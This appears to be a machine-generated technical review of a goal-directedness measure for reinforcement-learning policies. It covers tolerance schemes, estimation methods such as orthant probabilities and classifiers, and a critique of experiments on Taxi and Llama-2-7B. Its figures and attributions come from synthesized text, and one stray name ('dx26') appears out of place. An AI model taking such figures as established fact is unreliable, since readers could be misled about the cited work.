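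MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a similar effect when they made a task easier. Their agent moved around a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge, and they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. As the goal grew, the optimal policy's goal-directedness with respect to the task's own reward fell. They explain that when more policies do well on a reward function, doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

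### ε-greedy sampling

The ε-greedy method allows for mistakes according to how often they happen, regardless of how much reward they lose. It draws a reward function, finds the best action in each state and then, with probability ε, replaces it with an action drawn uniformly from all those available. *Agent Spaces* (2021) gives this standard definition, in which the random draw can pick the best action again. With four doors and ε = 0.1, the best door therefore has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, and each of the other three has 0.025. To get a deterministic policy, the sampler chooses one door this way for each room and keeps that choice.

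If A is the best exit, the probability that all ten rooms lead to A is 0.925^10 = 0.459. A is the best exit for a quarter of reward functions, so

P(all ten to A) = 1/4 × 0.459 = 0.115

The chance that ten slips produce the same policy when another exit is best is too small to matter. Dividing by 4^−10, the probability under uniform policy sampling (UPS), gives G ≈ 120,000, or 16.9 bits. Allowing for mistakes therefore lowers the consistent policy's score by only 1.1 bits, from 18 to 16.9.

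Sending one room to B replaces a factor of 0.925 with 0.025. This divides the probability by 37, which reduces the saving by log₂(37) = 5.2 bits, to 11.7. A second stray room reduces it to 6.5 bits and a third to 1.2, and with a fourth the policy scores below chance. Each stray room reduces the saving by the same amount as long as one exit clearly has the most rooms.

The choice of ε matters here too, as the scores in bits show.

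| ε | All ten to A | Nine to A, one to B | Seven to A, three to B | Five to A, five to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.9 | 9.3 | −8.0 | −24.3 |
| 0.1 | 16.9 | 11.7 | 1.2 | −8.2 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 | 4.2 | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small ε penalizes mistakes heavily, and at ε = 1 the sampler is identical to UPS. In between, each policy scores highest at the ε where the sampler makes mistakes as often as the policy does. For example, the policy with one stray room scores highest at ε = 0.13, where the sampler chooses the wrong door a tenth of the time on average.

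Orseau and colleagues define ε so that a mistake is always a non-optimal action, and they say that this departs from the standard definition. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) uses the same version under the name ζ-greedy, and notes that ζ = 1 produces bad behaviour while ε = 1 produces random behaviour. With four actions and one best action, ζ equals 0.75ε, so a value of 0.1 means 7.5% non-optimal actions under the standard definition and 10% under the other. A report therefore has to say which it uses.

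Both definitions treat choosing a door to the second-best exit as just as bad a mistake as choosing a door to the worst. This explains why the even split between A and B does much worse in the ε-greedy table than in the shortfall table. A Boltzmann policy makes large mistakes less often than small ones. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected return and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is negative the agent favours bad actions.

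MacDermott and colleagues build their measure on policies of this kind without fixing β in advance. For a given reward function, they choose the β that best predicts the observed behaviour and measure how much better that prediction is than a uniform guess. In one example, a mouse choosing between two directions goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. It scores 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random. A mouse that always runs away also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, for readers who don't want to call such policies goal-directed.

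### Plotting the score against the tolerance

No single tolerance is right for every policy, so an analyst should calculate the score for a range of tolerances and plot the scores. For the shortfall, the range should start at zero and stop well before the shortfall of random behaviour. For ε-greedy sampling, ε can run from near zero to 1, where every score is zero.

The curve of score against tolerance shows more than a single score would. A perfectly consistent policy scores highest at zero tolerance and then declines, while a mostly consistent policy starts very low, rises steeply and peaks at a small tolerance. If the score becomes positive only at a large tolerance, as it does for the even split under ε-greedy sampling, the evidence for a goal is weak. The two-state example would show a jump at a tolerance of 0.5, which is a reason to be suspicious of any score computed at that tolerance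 or higher.

If two policies' curves of score against tolerance cross, which policy scores higher depends on the tolerance, so the reported results should include the range of tolerances over which each is ahead. Someone who needs a single number should choose the tolerance before looking at the policy, since choosing it afterwards to maximize the score inflates the result.

Another option is to average over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do in their formula for agents. In the rooms-and-exits example, this gives 14.5 bits for the consistent policy, 9.6 with one stray room, 3.0 with three and 0.7 for the even split. The consistent policy loses 3.5 of its 18 bits because the average includes error rates that fit it poorly. The even split scores slightly above zero because the average also includes agents that nearly always avoid the best door, and an agent avoiding C or D could easily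 send its rooms to A and B.

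## Estimating the fraction in larger environments

The fractions so far came from environments small or symmetrical enough to work out by hand. Computing the fraction for ten states and four actions already takes a computer, and a few hundred states require approximations that can be very inaccurate. The hard part is finding how often uniform reward sampling (URS) produces the policy, while the baseline, uniform policy sampling (UPS), is easier to compute.

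### Drawing rewards and counting hits

The simplest method is to draw a reward function, solve the environment for its optimal policy and check whether that is the policy being scored. After many draws, the share that match estimates the fraction. This method works for any reward distribution and any tolerance, so it is also a good check on faster methods.

Sampling reward functions can require many draws. If a policy is rarely optimal, estimating its fraction with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 draws in which it is optimal. In the rooms-and-exits example, with rewards on the exits, "all rooms to A" is optimal for a quarter of reward functions, so 300 draws are enough. But an average policy among 1,048,576 is optimal in about one draw per million, so the same precision takes about 105 million draws.

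If N draws produce no hits, the fraction is probably below 3/N. This is a 95% upper limit, because a fraction of 3/N would produce N misses about 5% of the time. For 10,000 draws the limit is 0.0003. Multiplying it by the number of policies gives an upper limit of 314, or 8.3 bits, on the goal-directedness ratio G. A policy with no hits in 10,000 draws could therefore be one that is never optimal or one that is optimal 300 times as often as chance.

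Another mistake is to draw reward functions, pick the most common optimal policy and score it from the same draws. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for environments with random transition probabilities, and the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. A policy that appeared twice would get an estimated G of 210. But if all 1,048,576 policies were equally likely, each would have a true G of 1, and 10,000 draws would still contain about 48 matching pairs, so some policy would almost certainly appear twice.

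The matching pairs are more informative than the most common policy. Multiplying the share of pairs that match by the number of policies estimates the average G of policies drawn by URS. With 10,000 draws there are about 50 million pairs, and 480 matches instead of 48 would mean an average G of about 10. This estimate takes little compute, so it is a good way to check whether the environment can produce high scores at all before working on a particular policy.

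A program can score one policy without solving the environment for each sampled reward function. The policy is optimal when the reward function satisfies a fixed set of inequalities, so the program can compute their weights once and test every sample against them. With ten states, four actions and rewards that depend only on the state, a test takes at most 300 multiplications, and most samples fail one of the first few inequalities. This reduces the computation per sample, but reward functions that make the policy optimal are as rare as before.

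### A shortcut when every action has its own reward

Counting wastes most draws because each scores either 0 or 1. If each action in each state has its own independent reward, nearly every draw can yield a partial score.

A policy in the ten-state environment uses ten of the 40 rewards. Suppose a program draws only those ten and calculates the policy's return V from each state. Taking another action once, in state s, is no improvement if that action's reward is at most

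t = V(s) − γV(s′)

where s′ is the state it leads to. Each of the 30 unused rewards appears in only one such condition. Once the ten used rewards are known, the 30 conditions are therefore independent, and the probability that they all hold is the product of 30 separate probabilities. For rewards between −1 and 1, each of these is (1 + t)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The average of the product over many draws is the fraction.

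The 29.2% for "always move" under uniform rewards came from the same calculation, with an integral instead of random draws. The method works for any distribution of independent rewards whose cumulative probabilities are easy to calculate, including the Cauchy. In a deterministic environment with transition rewards, the analyst must first merge actions that lead from the same state to the same next state.

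At γ = 0, the saving can be calculated exactly. Every policy then has a fraction of 4^−10, and estimating it with an error of 10% takes about 389,000 draws instead of 105 million. At higher discount factors, the saving depends on the policy, so the analyst should compare several independent runs.

### Normal rewards and orthant probabilities

The shortcut fails with state rewards because each reward affects many inequalities at once. If the rewards are normally distributed, the approach behind the arcsine formula still applies, but with 30 conditions instead of two. Statisticians call the result an orthant probability, where an orthant is the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant.

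Alan Genz published the most widely used method in 1992, and *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) describes it step by step. The program first rotates the axes so that the first inequality involves only one random number, the second involves two, and so on. It calculates the probability that the first inequality holds and draws the first number from the range where it does. Given that number, it does the same for the second inequality and the second number, and continues through the rest. The product of these probabilities is one estimate, and the program averages the estimates from many runs.

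"Always stay" with γ = 0.9 has two inequalities, whose correlation is −0.989. The first inequality holds with probability 1/2. If the first number drawn is 0.5, the second has to be above 3.34, which has probability 0.0004, so the run's estimate is 1/2 × 0.0004 = 0.0002. If the first number is 0.1, the second only has to be above 0.67, and the estimate is 0.126. The true fraction is 0.024. The method needs roughly an eighth as many draws as counting for the same accuracy, but a minority of runs with a small first number contribute most of the total.

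That imbalance gets worse with more inequalities. Botev warns that the estimated error can be very small when the true error is huge, because the runs that contribute most to the estimate may not have occurred yet. He also finds that Genz's method does poorly with negative correlations. These are common for policies that are optimal for few reward functions, such as "always stay", so the method is least reliable for low scores.

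Botev's method, minimax tilting, shifts the distribution of each random number towards the values that matter and corrects for the shift afterwards. It chooses the shifts that minimize the largest possible correction, a problem with a single solution. In one of his tests with 20 variables, the estimated error was 37% for Genz's method and 0.03% for minimax tilting. Past 25 variables, Genz's method gave no meaningful result in that test, while minimax tilting still had an error of 0.06% at 50. Minimax tilting also gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability, and therefore on G. Botev says it is generally reliable up to about 100 dimensions.

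It does require the inequalities to be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than there are rewards. Thirty inequalities with 40 action rewards meet this condition, since each unused reward appears in just one of them, but 30 inequalities with ten state rewards don't. Genz's method can still handle the second case, which is a singular problem. According to R Documentation's *pmvnorm*, the standard function for the method in the statistics language R covers both singular and non-singular problems.

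### Tightening the inequalities in steps

*Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig, 2019) gives a different method, which allows more inequalities than rewards. It first relaxes the inequalities so that each quantity only has to be above a negative limit instead of zero, with the limit chosen so that half of all random reward functions qualify. It then draws new reward functions from among those that qualify and raises the limit until half of these remain, repeating this until the limit reaches zero. Each step halves the probability, so a fraction of 2^−20 takes about 20 steps.

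The number of steps is therefore roughly the number of bits needed to describe the policy through rewards. The policy "all rooms to A" would take two steps, and an average policy among 4^10 would take 20. The program adds logarithms, so tiny fractions don't cause numerical problems.

The new draws have to come from inside a region that may be extremely small. The program starts from a reward function in that region, draws a random ellipse through it, calculates where the ellipse crosses each boundary, and picks a random point on the part that lies inside, so it never has to reject a draw. Successive draws resemble each other, so Gessner and colleagues keep only every tenth one when they place the limits. They then estimate the probability with a separate set of draws, because reusing the first set would bias the result.

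On a test problem with 500 variables and an exact answer of 2^−124.6, the method found the right order of magnitude with fairly few draws. Sixteen draws per step were enough to place the limits beforehand. Counting would need about 10^38 draws to get a single hit.

### The procedure for ten states and 30 inequalities

1. Merge actions that do the same thing, then number the rest so that the policy takes action 1 in every state.

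2. Calculate (I − γP₁)⁻¹, the ten-by-ten table of visit distributions.

3. Build a table of weights, B, with one row for each inequality. For state rewards, this means stacking (P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ for the three other actions, which gives 30 rows and ten columns. For action rewards there are 40 columns. The row for action a in state s then holds the policy's visits from s, minus γ times its expected visits from the next state, and a −1 for the reward of action a itself.

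4. With state rewards, check that the fraction isn't exactly zero. A linear program, which maximizes a quantity subject to linear limits, can find the rewards between −1 and 1 that make the smallest of the 30 quantities as large as possible. If that maximum is zero, so is the fraction. Random draws could never prove this.

5. Calculate the covariance table BBᵀ and give it to Genz's method with lower limits of 0 and no upper limits. Alternatively, use minimax tilting for action rewards or the step-by-step method for either kind.

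6. Multiply the result by the number of policies to get G, and take the logarithm for bits.

The analyst should first test the software on a problem with a known answer, such as the rooms example with two exits and rewards on both doors and exits. If the rewards are normal, every pair of its ten inequalities has a correlation of 1/2, and the probability that all ten rooms lead to A is exactly 1/11. *New Numerical Algorithm for Multivariate Normal Probabilities in Package mvtnorm* (Mi, Miwa and Hothorn, 2009) describes another algorithm, by Miwa and others, which R users can run as a cross-check for small environments. Botev puts its practical limit at about ten dimensions, because its running time grows with the factorial of the number of dimensions. That is enough for three states with four actions, which have nine inequalities.

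### What the orthant route leaves out

This method gives the fraction only for normally distributed rewards. Uniform rewards require counting or the shortcut for action rewards. Sparse rewards require counting that treats ties fairly, since testing the inequalities gives every tied policy full credit.

*On Multivariate t and Gauss Probabilities in R*, by Hothorn, Bretz and Genz, describes an R package that calculates probabilities for both the normal distribution and the multivariate t distribution, which has heavier tails. A draw from the multivariate t is a normal draw with all its values multiplied by the same random positive number. This changes only the scale of the rewards, not which policies are optimal, so the fraction is the same as for normal rewards. Drawing each reward independently from a heavy-tailed distribution gives a different fraction.

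The orthant method also works only for exact optimality. The 30 inequalities cover single departures from the policy, which is enough to establish optimality but not near-optimality. A policy may fail an inequality slightly and still be within the tolerance, or fail several by amounts that add up to a large loss. Testing near-optimality directly would require comparing the policy with over a million others.

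For a fixed tolerance ε, though, the same software can give bounds on the fraction. A policy is within ε of the best return from every starting state if no single departure from it gains more than (1 − γ)ε, and it is not if any departure gains more than ε. Running the calculation with a slack of (1 − γ)ε therefore gives a lower bound, and running it with a slack of ε gives an upper bound. The bounds are often far apart at γ = 0.9, where the second slack is ten times the first. A tolerance defined as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns requires counting instead.

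### Training a classifier

Xu and Rivera estimate G without calculating the fraction at all. They generate many policies, half by URS and half by UPS, and train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from URS. By Bayes' rule,

p = ½P(π | URS) / [½P(π | URS) + ½P(π | UPS)]

and 1 − p has the same denominator with ½P(π | UPS) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and the halves:

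p/(1 − p) = P(π | URS)/P(π | UPS) = G

The half-and-half mix matters. With three URS policies for every UPS policy, p/(1 − p) would be 3G.

The formula needs an accurate probability, whereas most classifiers only have to get the label right. Accuracy is a poor guide here. In the two-state example with normal transition rewards, the best possible classifier answers "URS" for every policy except "always stay", and it is right only 61% of the time:

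½(0.336 + 0.336 + 0.304 + 0.25) = 0.613

In the two-state example, the perfect classifier has a log loss (the usual measure of a classifier's error) of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always answers 50%. Its values of G are exactly right, but it can't achieve a lower loss because the two samplers produce similar policies. In their Taxi experiments, Xu and Rivera kept only classifiers with a test loss below 0.6, a cutoff that would have excluded this perfect classifier. Selecting classifiers this way also favours those that happened to score well on a small test set.

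A better check is whether the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the fresh policies it rates p = 0.9 come from URS. Confident ratings take a lot of data to check, since confirming a rating of 0.999 at the 95% level takes about 3,000 policies with that rating, even if all of them come from URS. Another check is to average p/(1 − p) over fresh UPS policies. G averages 1 under UPS, so an average well above 1 means the classifier is overconfident. An average below 1 shows little, because a few very rare policies may account for most of G's average and be missing from the sample.

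### What the classifier can see

A classifier estimates G from the features it receives. In their ten-state experiments, Xu and Rivera tried several sets of hand-made features, such as the number of states where the policy stays put and the number of steps before it starts to repeat itself. The classifier gives the same rating to all policies with the same features, so its rating can at best equal the average G of those policies.

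Suppose the only feature in the two-state example is whether the policy stays when it is in A. "Always stay" and "settle in A" then form one group and both get G = 0.72, although their true values are 0.09 and 1.35, respectively. In the rooms-and-exits example, a classifier whose only feature is whether the first two rooms lead to the same exit gives G = 4 to every policy where they do. These policies include "all rooms to A", which has a true G of 262,144, and policies that send the other eight rooms to random exits, which have a true G of 0.

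Xu and Rivera also generated 10,000 different environments for this experiment, and the features contain little information about which one a policy belongs to. The ratings therefore average over environments as well as policies. They tried giving the classifier the whole policy and the full transition table, which in principle contain everything it needs, but they point out that this information must be processed further before a classifier can use it. They suggest a graph neural network, which follows the connections between states, and used one for Taxi.

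### How many bits the data can support

Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so there are 6^500 policies and log₂ G can reach about 1,290 bits. Xu and Rivera trained their Taxi classifiers on 50 policies from each of two samplers. If a pattern appears in all 50 policies from one sampler and in none of the 50 from the other, its true frequency could still be as low as 94% in the first and as high as 6% in the second. The samples therefore support a ratio of only about 16, or 4 bits. The classifier may well return p = 0.9999999 for a policy with that pattern, but the extra digits come from the classifier's design and the length of its training.

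Chaining baselines would not close the gap, because covering 1,290 bits at 4 bits per link would take over 300 links. The step-by-step method for normal rewards also uses a chain, with one bit per link, but its links need no classifier.

For large environments, it may be better to skip the yes-or-no question and estimate a policy's probability under URS directly, since its probability under UPS is already known. An analyst could train a model on URS policies to predict the action in each state from the actions in the states before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole policy. Each state adds its own bits to the score, so the method doesn't depend on telling apart probabilities close to 1. The model's probabilities also add up to 1 over all policies, so at most one random policy in 2^b can save b bits, even if the model is poor. A model trained on only 50 policies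 would learn little, but it would give low scores rather than falsely high ones.

### Training traces

Finding an optimal policy for each reward function may take too long in a very large environment. Xu and Rivera instead train an agent on each reward function and use whatever policy it learns. In Taxi they used Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the return of each action in each state. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

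Using trained policies instead of URS changes the estimate, because URS weights each policy by its exact share of reward functions, while training weights it by how often the learning algorithm produces it. If the classifier compares trained policies with random ones, any trace of training will help it tell them apart, even one unrelated to goals.

Such traces can be large. Suppose a Q-learning agent never visits 100 of the 500 states during training. Its estimates there stay at their starting value of zero, and many programs break ties by choosing the first action, so every trained policy takes the first action in those 100 states. A random policy does so with probability 6^−100, so this software default adds 258 bits of apparent goal-directedness.

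Xu and Rivera themselves warn that a classifier that picks up the biases of the training process measures "how much" the policies were trained instead of their goal-directedness. They took several precautions against this. Their tables of estimates contained much smaller numbers after training on sparse rewards than on dense ones, so they showed the classifier only the resulting policies. They also included policies from Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method, so that not all the policies came from the same algorithm. And they often compared policies trained on sparse rewards with policies trained on dense ones, instead of comparing trained policies with random ones, so that both groups had been through training. The classifier then can't rely on effects of training that the two groups share, but sparse rewards can also have effects of their own, for example because agents learn more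 slowly when most states give no signal.

Solving Taxi exactly would remove the problem. The environment has 500 states, which is small for standard solvers, though Xu and Rivera describe it as too complex for them. Policy iteration, a common solver, solves 500 linear equations in each round, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Trained policies are only necessary when there are too many states to list.

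If policies must be trained, the analyst should first check how close each one comes to the best known return for its reward function. One control is to train two groups of policies on the same kind of rewards, one group for longer than the other, and see whether a classifier can tell them apart. If it can, it is detecting the amount of training. Another control is to train the classifier on policies from one learning algorithm and test it on policies from a different one.

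### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No hits after many draws | The fraction is below about 3/N, or exactly zero | Run the linear program, then tighten the inequalities in steps |
| Fractions in a small environment add up to more than 1 | Duplicate actions, or full credit for ties | Merge duplicates and split ties equally |
| The step-by-step method gets ever closer to zero slack without reaching it | No reward function makes the policy strictly best | Run the linear program |
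| Genz's method gives different answers when the inequalities are reordered | A few runs carry most of the total | Use minimax tilting or the step-by-step method |
| Heavy-tailed rewards give exactly the normal answer | The software uses a multivariate t distribution | Draw the rewards independently and count |
| Classifier accuracy is only slightly above 50% | The samplers may really be similar | Count matching pairs among URS policies |
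| Ratings crowd near 0 or 1 | The samplers are too easy to tell apart, or training left a trace | Report only the bits that the data support |
| p/(1 − p) averages far above 1 on fresh UPS policies | The classifier is overconfident | Recalibrate it on new policies |
| Very different policies get the same score | The features put them in one group | Add features, or give the classifier the whole policy |
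| Low loss on training policies, high loss on new ones | Too few policies for the size of the classifier | Generate more policies or simplify the classifier |
| Scores rise with longer training while returns stay the same | The classifier is detecting training | Use exact solutions or a different learning algorithm |

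## What the experiments found

Xu and his co-authors tested the goal-directedness ratio G in small random environments, in Taxi and on a language model. They trained classifiers to tell two groups of policies apart rather than calculating an exact fraction for any single policy, so the results mainly show whether and how the groups differ. The work began during a research fellowship in early 2024, and Xu and Rivera call it "quite preliminary".

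### Ten states and four actions

Xu posted the first results in March 2024, with Ngo and Soto as co-authors. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and each state had at least one action that kept the agent there. For half of the environments, they solved for an optimal policy under sparse rewards drawn by uniform sparsity sampling (USS). For the other half, they picked a policy at random. The classifier's task was to tell the two groups apart without access to the rewards.

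Besides the raw list of actions, they tried three kinds of hand-made features:

- Self-loops: the states in which the policy stays put.
- Out-arrows: the number of states within one step of each state the policy visits, added up.
- Distance to a loop: the number of steps before the policy starts to repeat itself, together with the length of the loop.

Self-loops predicted the group best, followed by out-arrows and then distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, so the features seem to carry much the same information. Xu and Rivera show the accuracies only in charts, with error bars from 30 classifiers for each set of features. Adding the transition table to the raw list of actions made no difference, which suggests that the classifier couldn't compute where the actions led.

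More out-arrows made a policy more likely to count as optimal, and more self-loops made it less likely. Self-loops have this effect because optimal policies rarely stay put in many states. A random policy stays put in at least 2.5 of the ten states on average, since at least one action in four keeps it in place. An optimal policy stays in a state only if collecting the reward for staying there forever is better than anything else it can reach, and few states can meet that condition at once. For the same reason, "always stay" is rarely optimal in the two-state example.

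However, G doesn't steadily rise or fall with the number of self-loops. With uniform rewards in the two-state example, G is 1.17 for the policy with no self-loops ("always move"), 1.36 for the two policies with one (including "settle in A"), and 0.12 for the policy with two. Logistic regression on the number of self-loops can only produce a rating that steadily rises or falls, so it would wrongly put "always move" above "settle in A". A neural network can learn a curve, but the one in this experiment did not do significantly better than logistic regression. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifier needs a different architecture. The hand-made features may also leave out too much for any architecture to do better.

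They take the results as evidence that the measure is connected to power-seeking, since Turner and colleagues had found that optimal policies tend to keep options open. But the experiment compared optimal policies with random ones and included no agent whose goal-directedness was in doubt, so it mostly confirms that optimal policies have the properties the theory predicts.

The classifiers failed to separate USS policies from those drawn by uniform reward sampling (URS), which gives every transition a reward. The two groups were nearly the same, since a USS draw gives rewards to half of the transitions on average. In the two-state example, even the best possible classifier would tell USS from URS correctly only 53% of the time. dx26 found the failure a little surprising, because the same features could separate each group from random policies.

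### Environments with random transitions

Xu and Rivera also tried environments in which each action leads to every state with some randomly drawn probability. Across 10,000 reward draws, the optimal policies were spread nearly uniformly, and making the rewards sparser did not concentrate them on fewer policies. Deterministic environments with random connections gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

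This is probably because random transitions make the next state almost irrelevant to the choice of action. Every action can lead to any of the ten states, and the average value of the next state is similar for each action. If the probabilities come from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which favours no combination over another, then by a rough calculation only 2% to 4% of the variation between actions comes from where they lead, and the rest comes from the immediate reward. This is close to the case of γ = 0, where every policy has G = 1.

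However, the sample was too small to show that all scores are close to 1. No policy appeared more than three times, but only a policy with G of about 800 or more would probably have done so. Even so, we can learn little about an agent from a low score in an environment like this one.

### Two versions of the Taxi experiment

Taxi is a game on a grid of 25 squares, with five possible passenger locations (four stops and the taxi itself) and four destinations, which makes 500 states. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or drop them off. The reward is −1 for each step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and +20 for delivering the passenger, which ends the episode.

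Xu first ran the experiment in April 2024, and the paper with Rivera followed in October. Both versions used 50 agents trained on dense rewards (URS) and 50 trained on sparse ones, with classifiers trained to tell the groups apart from the policies alone. The April version placed sparse rewards only in terminal states, where an episode ends, while the October version placed them in a random 1% of all states, which is five states.

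Both versions produced classifiers with a test loss below 0.2, so sparse and dense training lead to different policies. The experiments then applied the classifiers to agents from outside the training set. Ordinary agents learned from Taxi's normal rewards. Tree-search agents used the ordinary agents' estimates to plan ahead for 1,000 iterations. Scrambled agents were ordinary agents with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

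| | April 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| States with rewards in the sparse group | Terminal states only | 1% of all states |
| Training for each reward function | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Ordinary agents | Looked sparse-trained up to about 10,000 episodes, then less so | Looked dense-trained, however long their training |
| Tree-search agents | Matched Xu's expectations | Rated much like ordinary agents, but less extreme |
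| Scrambled agents | Rated lower, as expected | Rated about the same as before scrambling |

The April and October versions rate ordinary agents differently, but they also define "sparse" differently. The April version put sparse rewards at the end of an episode, which is where Taxi gives its only positive reward. In October, the rewarded states could be anywhere, and an agent could earn the same reward repeatedly by staying in one or returning to it. Xu and Rivera suggest that ordinary agents looked dense-trained because an agent can deliver the passenger only once, although they call this explanation incomplete. If it is right, both ratings may be reasonable for their own kind of sparse reward, but neither establishes whether Taxi agents pursue sparse goals in general.

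Raising the share of rewarded states from 1% to 10% moved all the ratings considerably towards "sparse-trained". Nobody knows the correct rating for a Taxi agent, so the experiment can't show which percentage is better.

The effect of training length also changed between versions. In April, the ratings of ordinary agents started to fall after about 10,000 training episodes, ten times as many as the classifier's own examples had. Xu found this a little concerning because rating a model might take as much computation as training it. In October, the ratings stayed close to "dense-trained" at all but trivial training lengths. The paper describes this as good news, since examples with little training might then be enough. But a classifier would also give constant ratings if it relied on some habit that agents pick up early and never lose.

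### Agents with ten episodes of training

Another October classifier compared dense-trained policies with random ones. It rated ordinary Taxi agents as strongly dense-trained, which on this scale means strongly goal-directed. However, Xu and Rivera had trained these agents for only ten episodes each to avoid numerical problems. Taxi normally stops an episode after 200 steps, so ten episodes give at most 2,000 updates to a table of 3,000 entries, and an agent learns very little about delivering passengers in that time.

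Two simpler differences between trained and random policies could explain the high rating. A random policy chooses to pick up or drop off in a third of the states, nearly always without effect, so the taxi often stays put. Even a little training discourages this, because illegal attempts bring a large penalty. The second difference is in the 100 states where the passenger is already at the destination. Episodes never start in these states and end when the agent reaches one, so the agent never acts there, and a software default can give every trained policy the same action in all of them.

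A third set of test policies supports the idea that staying put affects the classifier's ratings. Xu and Rivera took trained Taxi policies, found the states where the taxi stays put, and changed about half of these actions to moves. They reasoned that under state rewards a nearly optimal policy should stay in good states. To their surprise, the changed policies got an even stronger "dense-trained" rating than the originals. This would make sense if the classifier had learned that random policies often stay put.

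The ratings also depended on which classifiers were kept. Classifiers with a higher test loss, 0.5 on average, tended to rate tree-search agents as less goal-directed than the ordinary agents they came from.

### The scrambled policies

The scrambled agents were a test of Wentworth's criterion, under which a policy is coherent only if the values of final states can explain all its choices. A taxi driving in circles fails the criterion, so its rating should have dropped, but in October it stayed about the same.

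Xu and Rivera then made a more drastic change. In every state, they swapped south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The taxi now drove in the opposite direction and tried to drop passengers off where it should have picked them up. It still stayed put in mostly the same states as before, and its rating didn't change.

The most informative result of the Taxi experiments was that the classifier gave the same rating to an agent that drives towards the passenger and one that drives away. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something like how often a policy stays in a state, and they counted the test as evidence against their method.

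They also considered whether Wentworth's criterion was the problem. The criterion allows no intermediate rewards, so an agent's estimate of an action's value should equal γ times the best estimate in the next state. The average gap between these two numbers grew as an agent learned Taxi, which they took as a sign that the criterion may be too strict.

The gap between each estimate and γ times the best next estimate would grow for any agent that learns Taxi well, so the increase isn't evidence against the criterion. All estimates start at zero, so the gap does too. In a fully trained table, each estimate equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best next estimate, so the gap equals the size of the immediate reward. This is 1 for a move and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, or about 4 on average over the six actions.

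Xu and Rivera moved the Taxi experiments to the appendix, where they call the tests on new policies inconclusive. They are more positive in the main text, citing the experiments as evidence that the definition is measurable. The results in the appendix support the narrower claim that a classifier can learn to separate policies trained on two kinds of reward.

In April, Xu also tried CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Its states are continuous, so the agent practically never returns to exactly the same one, and this made sparse rewards indistinguishable from dense ones. Dividing the states into a grid might solve this, but Xu didn't try it.

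### Llama-2-7B

Xu and Rivera couldn't use the graph network from Taxi for language models, because a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Exact calculation wouldn't have helped either, since every policy has G = 1 when rewards depend only on the final text.

They therefore fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, in two ways meant to be analogous to dense and sparse rewards. Normal fine-tuning, which they treated as dense, corrects the model on every token of an example text. The sparse version corrected it on one or ten tokens per text. According to the equation and the code, these tokens were selected at random, although another passage in the appendix refers to the last ones. They trained the models on GSM8K or Orca-Math, two collections of school-level math problems,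 and then trained classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing text.

In the first test, the classifier learned to separate one-token from all-token training on GSM8K. On models trained on Orca-Math, it correctly ranked one-token models as the sparsest, followed by ten-token models and then all-token models. In the second test, the classifier's sparse examples came only from ten-token models, but it still rated one-token models as sparser than ten-token models. Repeating the experiments with a different random seed changed the results very little.

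Xu and Rivera report more than 70% accuracy for the dense loss function. They also tested a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. The one-token classifier labelled it sparse with about 66% accuracy, a result they describe as tentative.

Each of these figures appears to cover one kind of model. A classifier that labeled models "dense" 70% of the time regardless of the input would also be right about 70% of the dense ones, so each accuracy should be reported with the error rate on the other group. The DPO result is also hard to interpret. Xu and Rivera treat DPO as sparse because it updates the model only once per text, but that update depends on every token in both answers. In April, Xu predicted that models trained with DPO would not look very coherent, since the method has no reward function. So the expected answer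 changed between the two versions, and the 66% fits only the later one.

The experiment is also a long way from the definition of G.

| Step in the definition | What the Llama experiment did |
|---|---|
| Draw many reward functions at random | Kept the correct texts fixed and varied how many tokens counted |
| Find an optimal policy for each one | Fine-tuned a model for a limited time |
| Examine the action chosen in each state | Examined internal activations |
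| Compare a policy's probability under two samplers | Measured how often a classifier identified the type of training |

The experiment didn't count any reward functions, and it had no equivalent of a random policy. Xu and Rivera say that the two losses are only analogous to sparse and dense rewards. They were interested in these losses because they suspect that dense training signals, such as those in ordinary language-model training, produce models without strong goals of their own. The experiment doesn't test this, since it never checks whether the models with sparse training behave in a more goal-directed way.

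A simpler explanation for the classifier's success is that the one-token models probably learned less, or less steadily, because one token per text provides much less information than all of them. The classifier's correct ordering of the one-, ten- and all-token models fits this explanation just as well, and so does the finding that detection improves with more training steps. One control would be to train a one-token model on more texts, until it has learned from as many tokens as the dense model. If the classifier could still tell them apart, the amount of training would be a less likely explanation.

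Xu and Rivera note that all their models started from Llama-2-7B and went through similar fine-tuning, so the classifiers may have picked up features of that process. They recommend adding other models, datasets and training settings.

### Later work on language models

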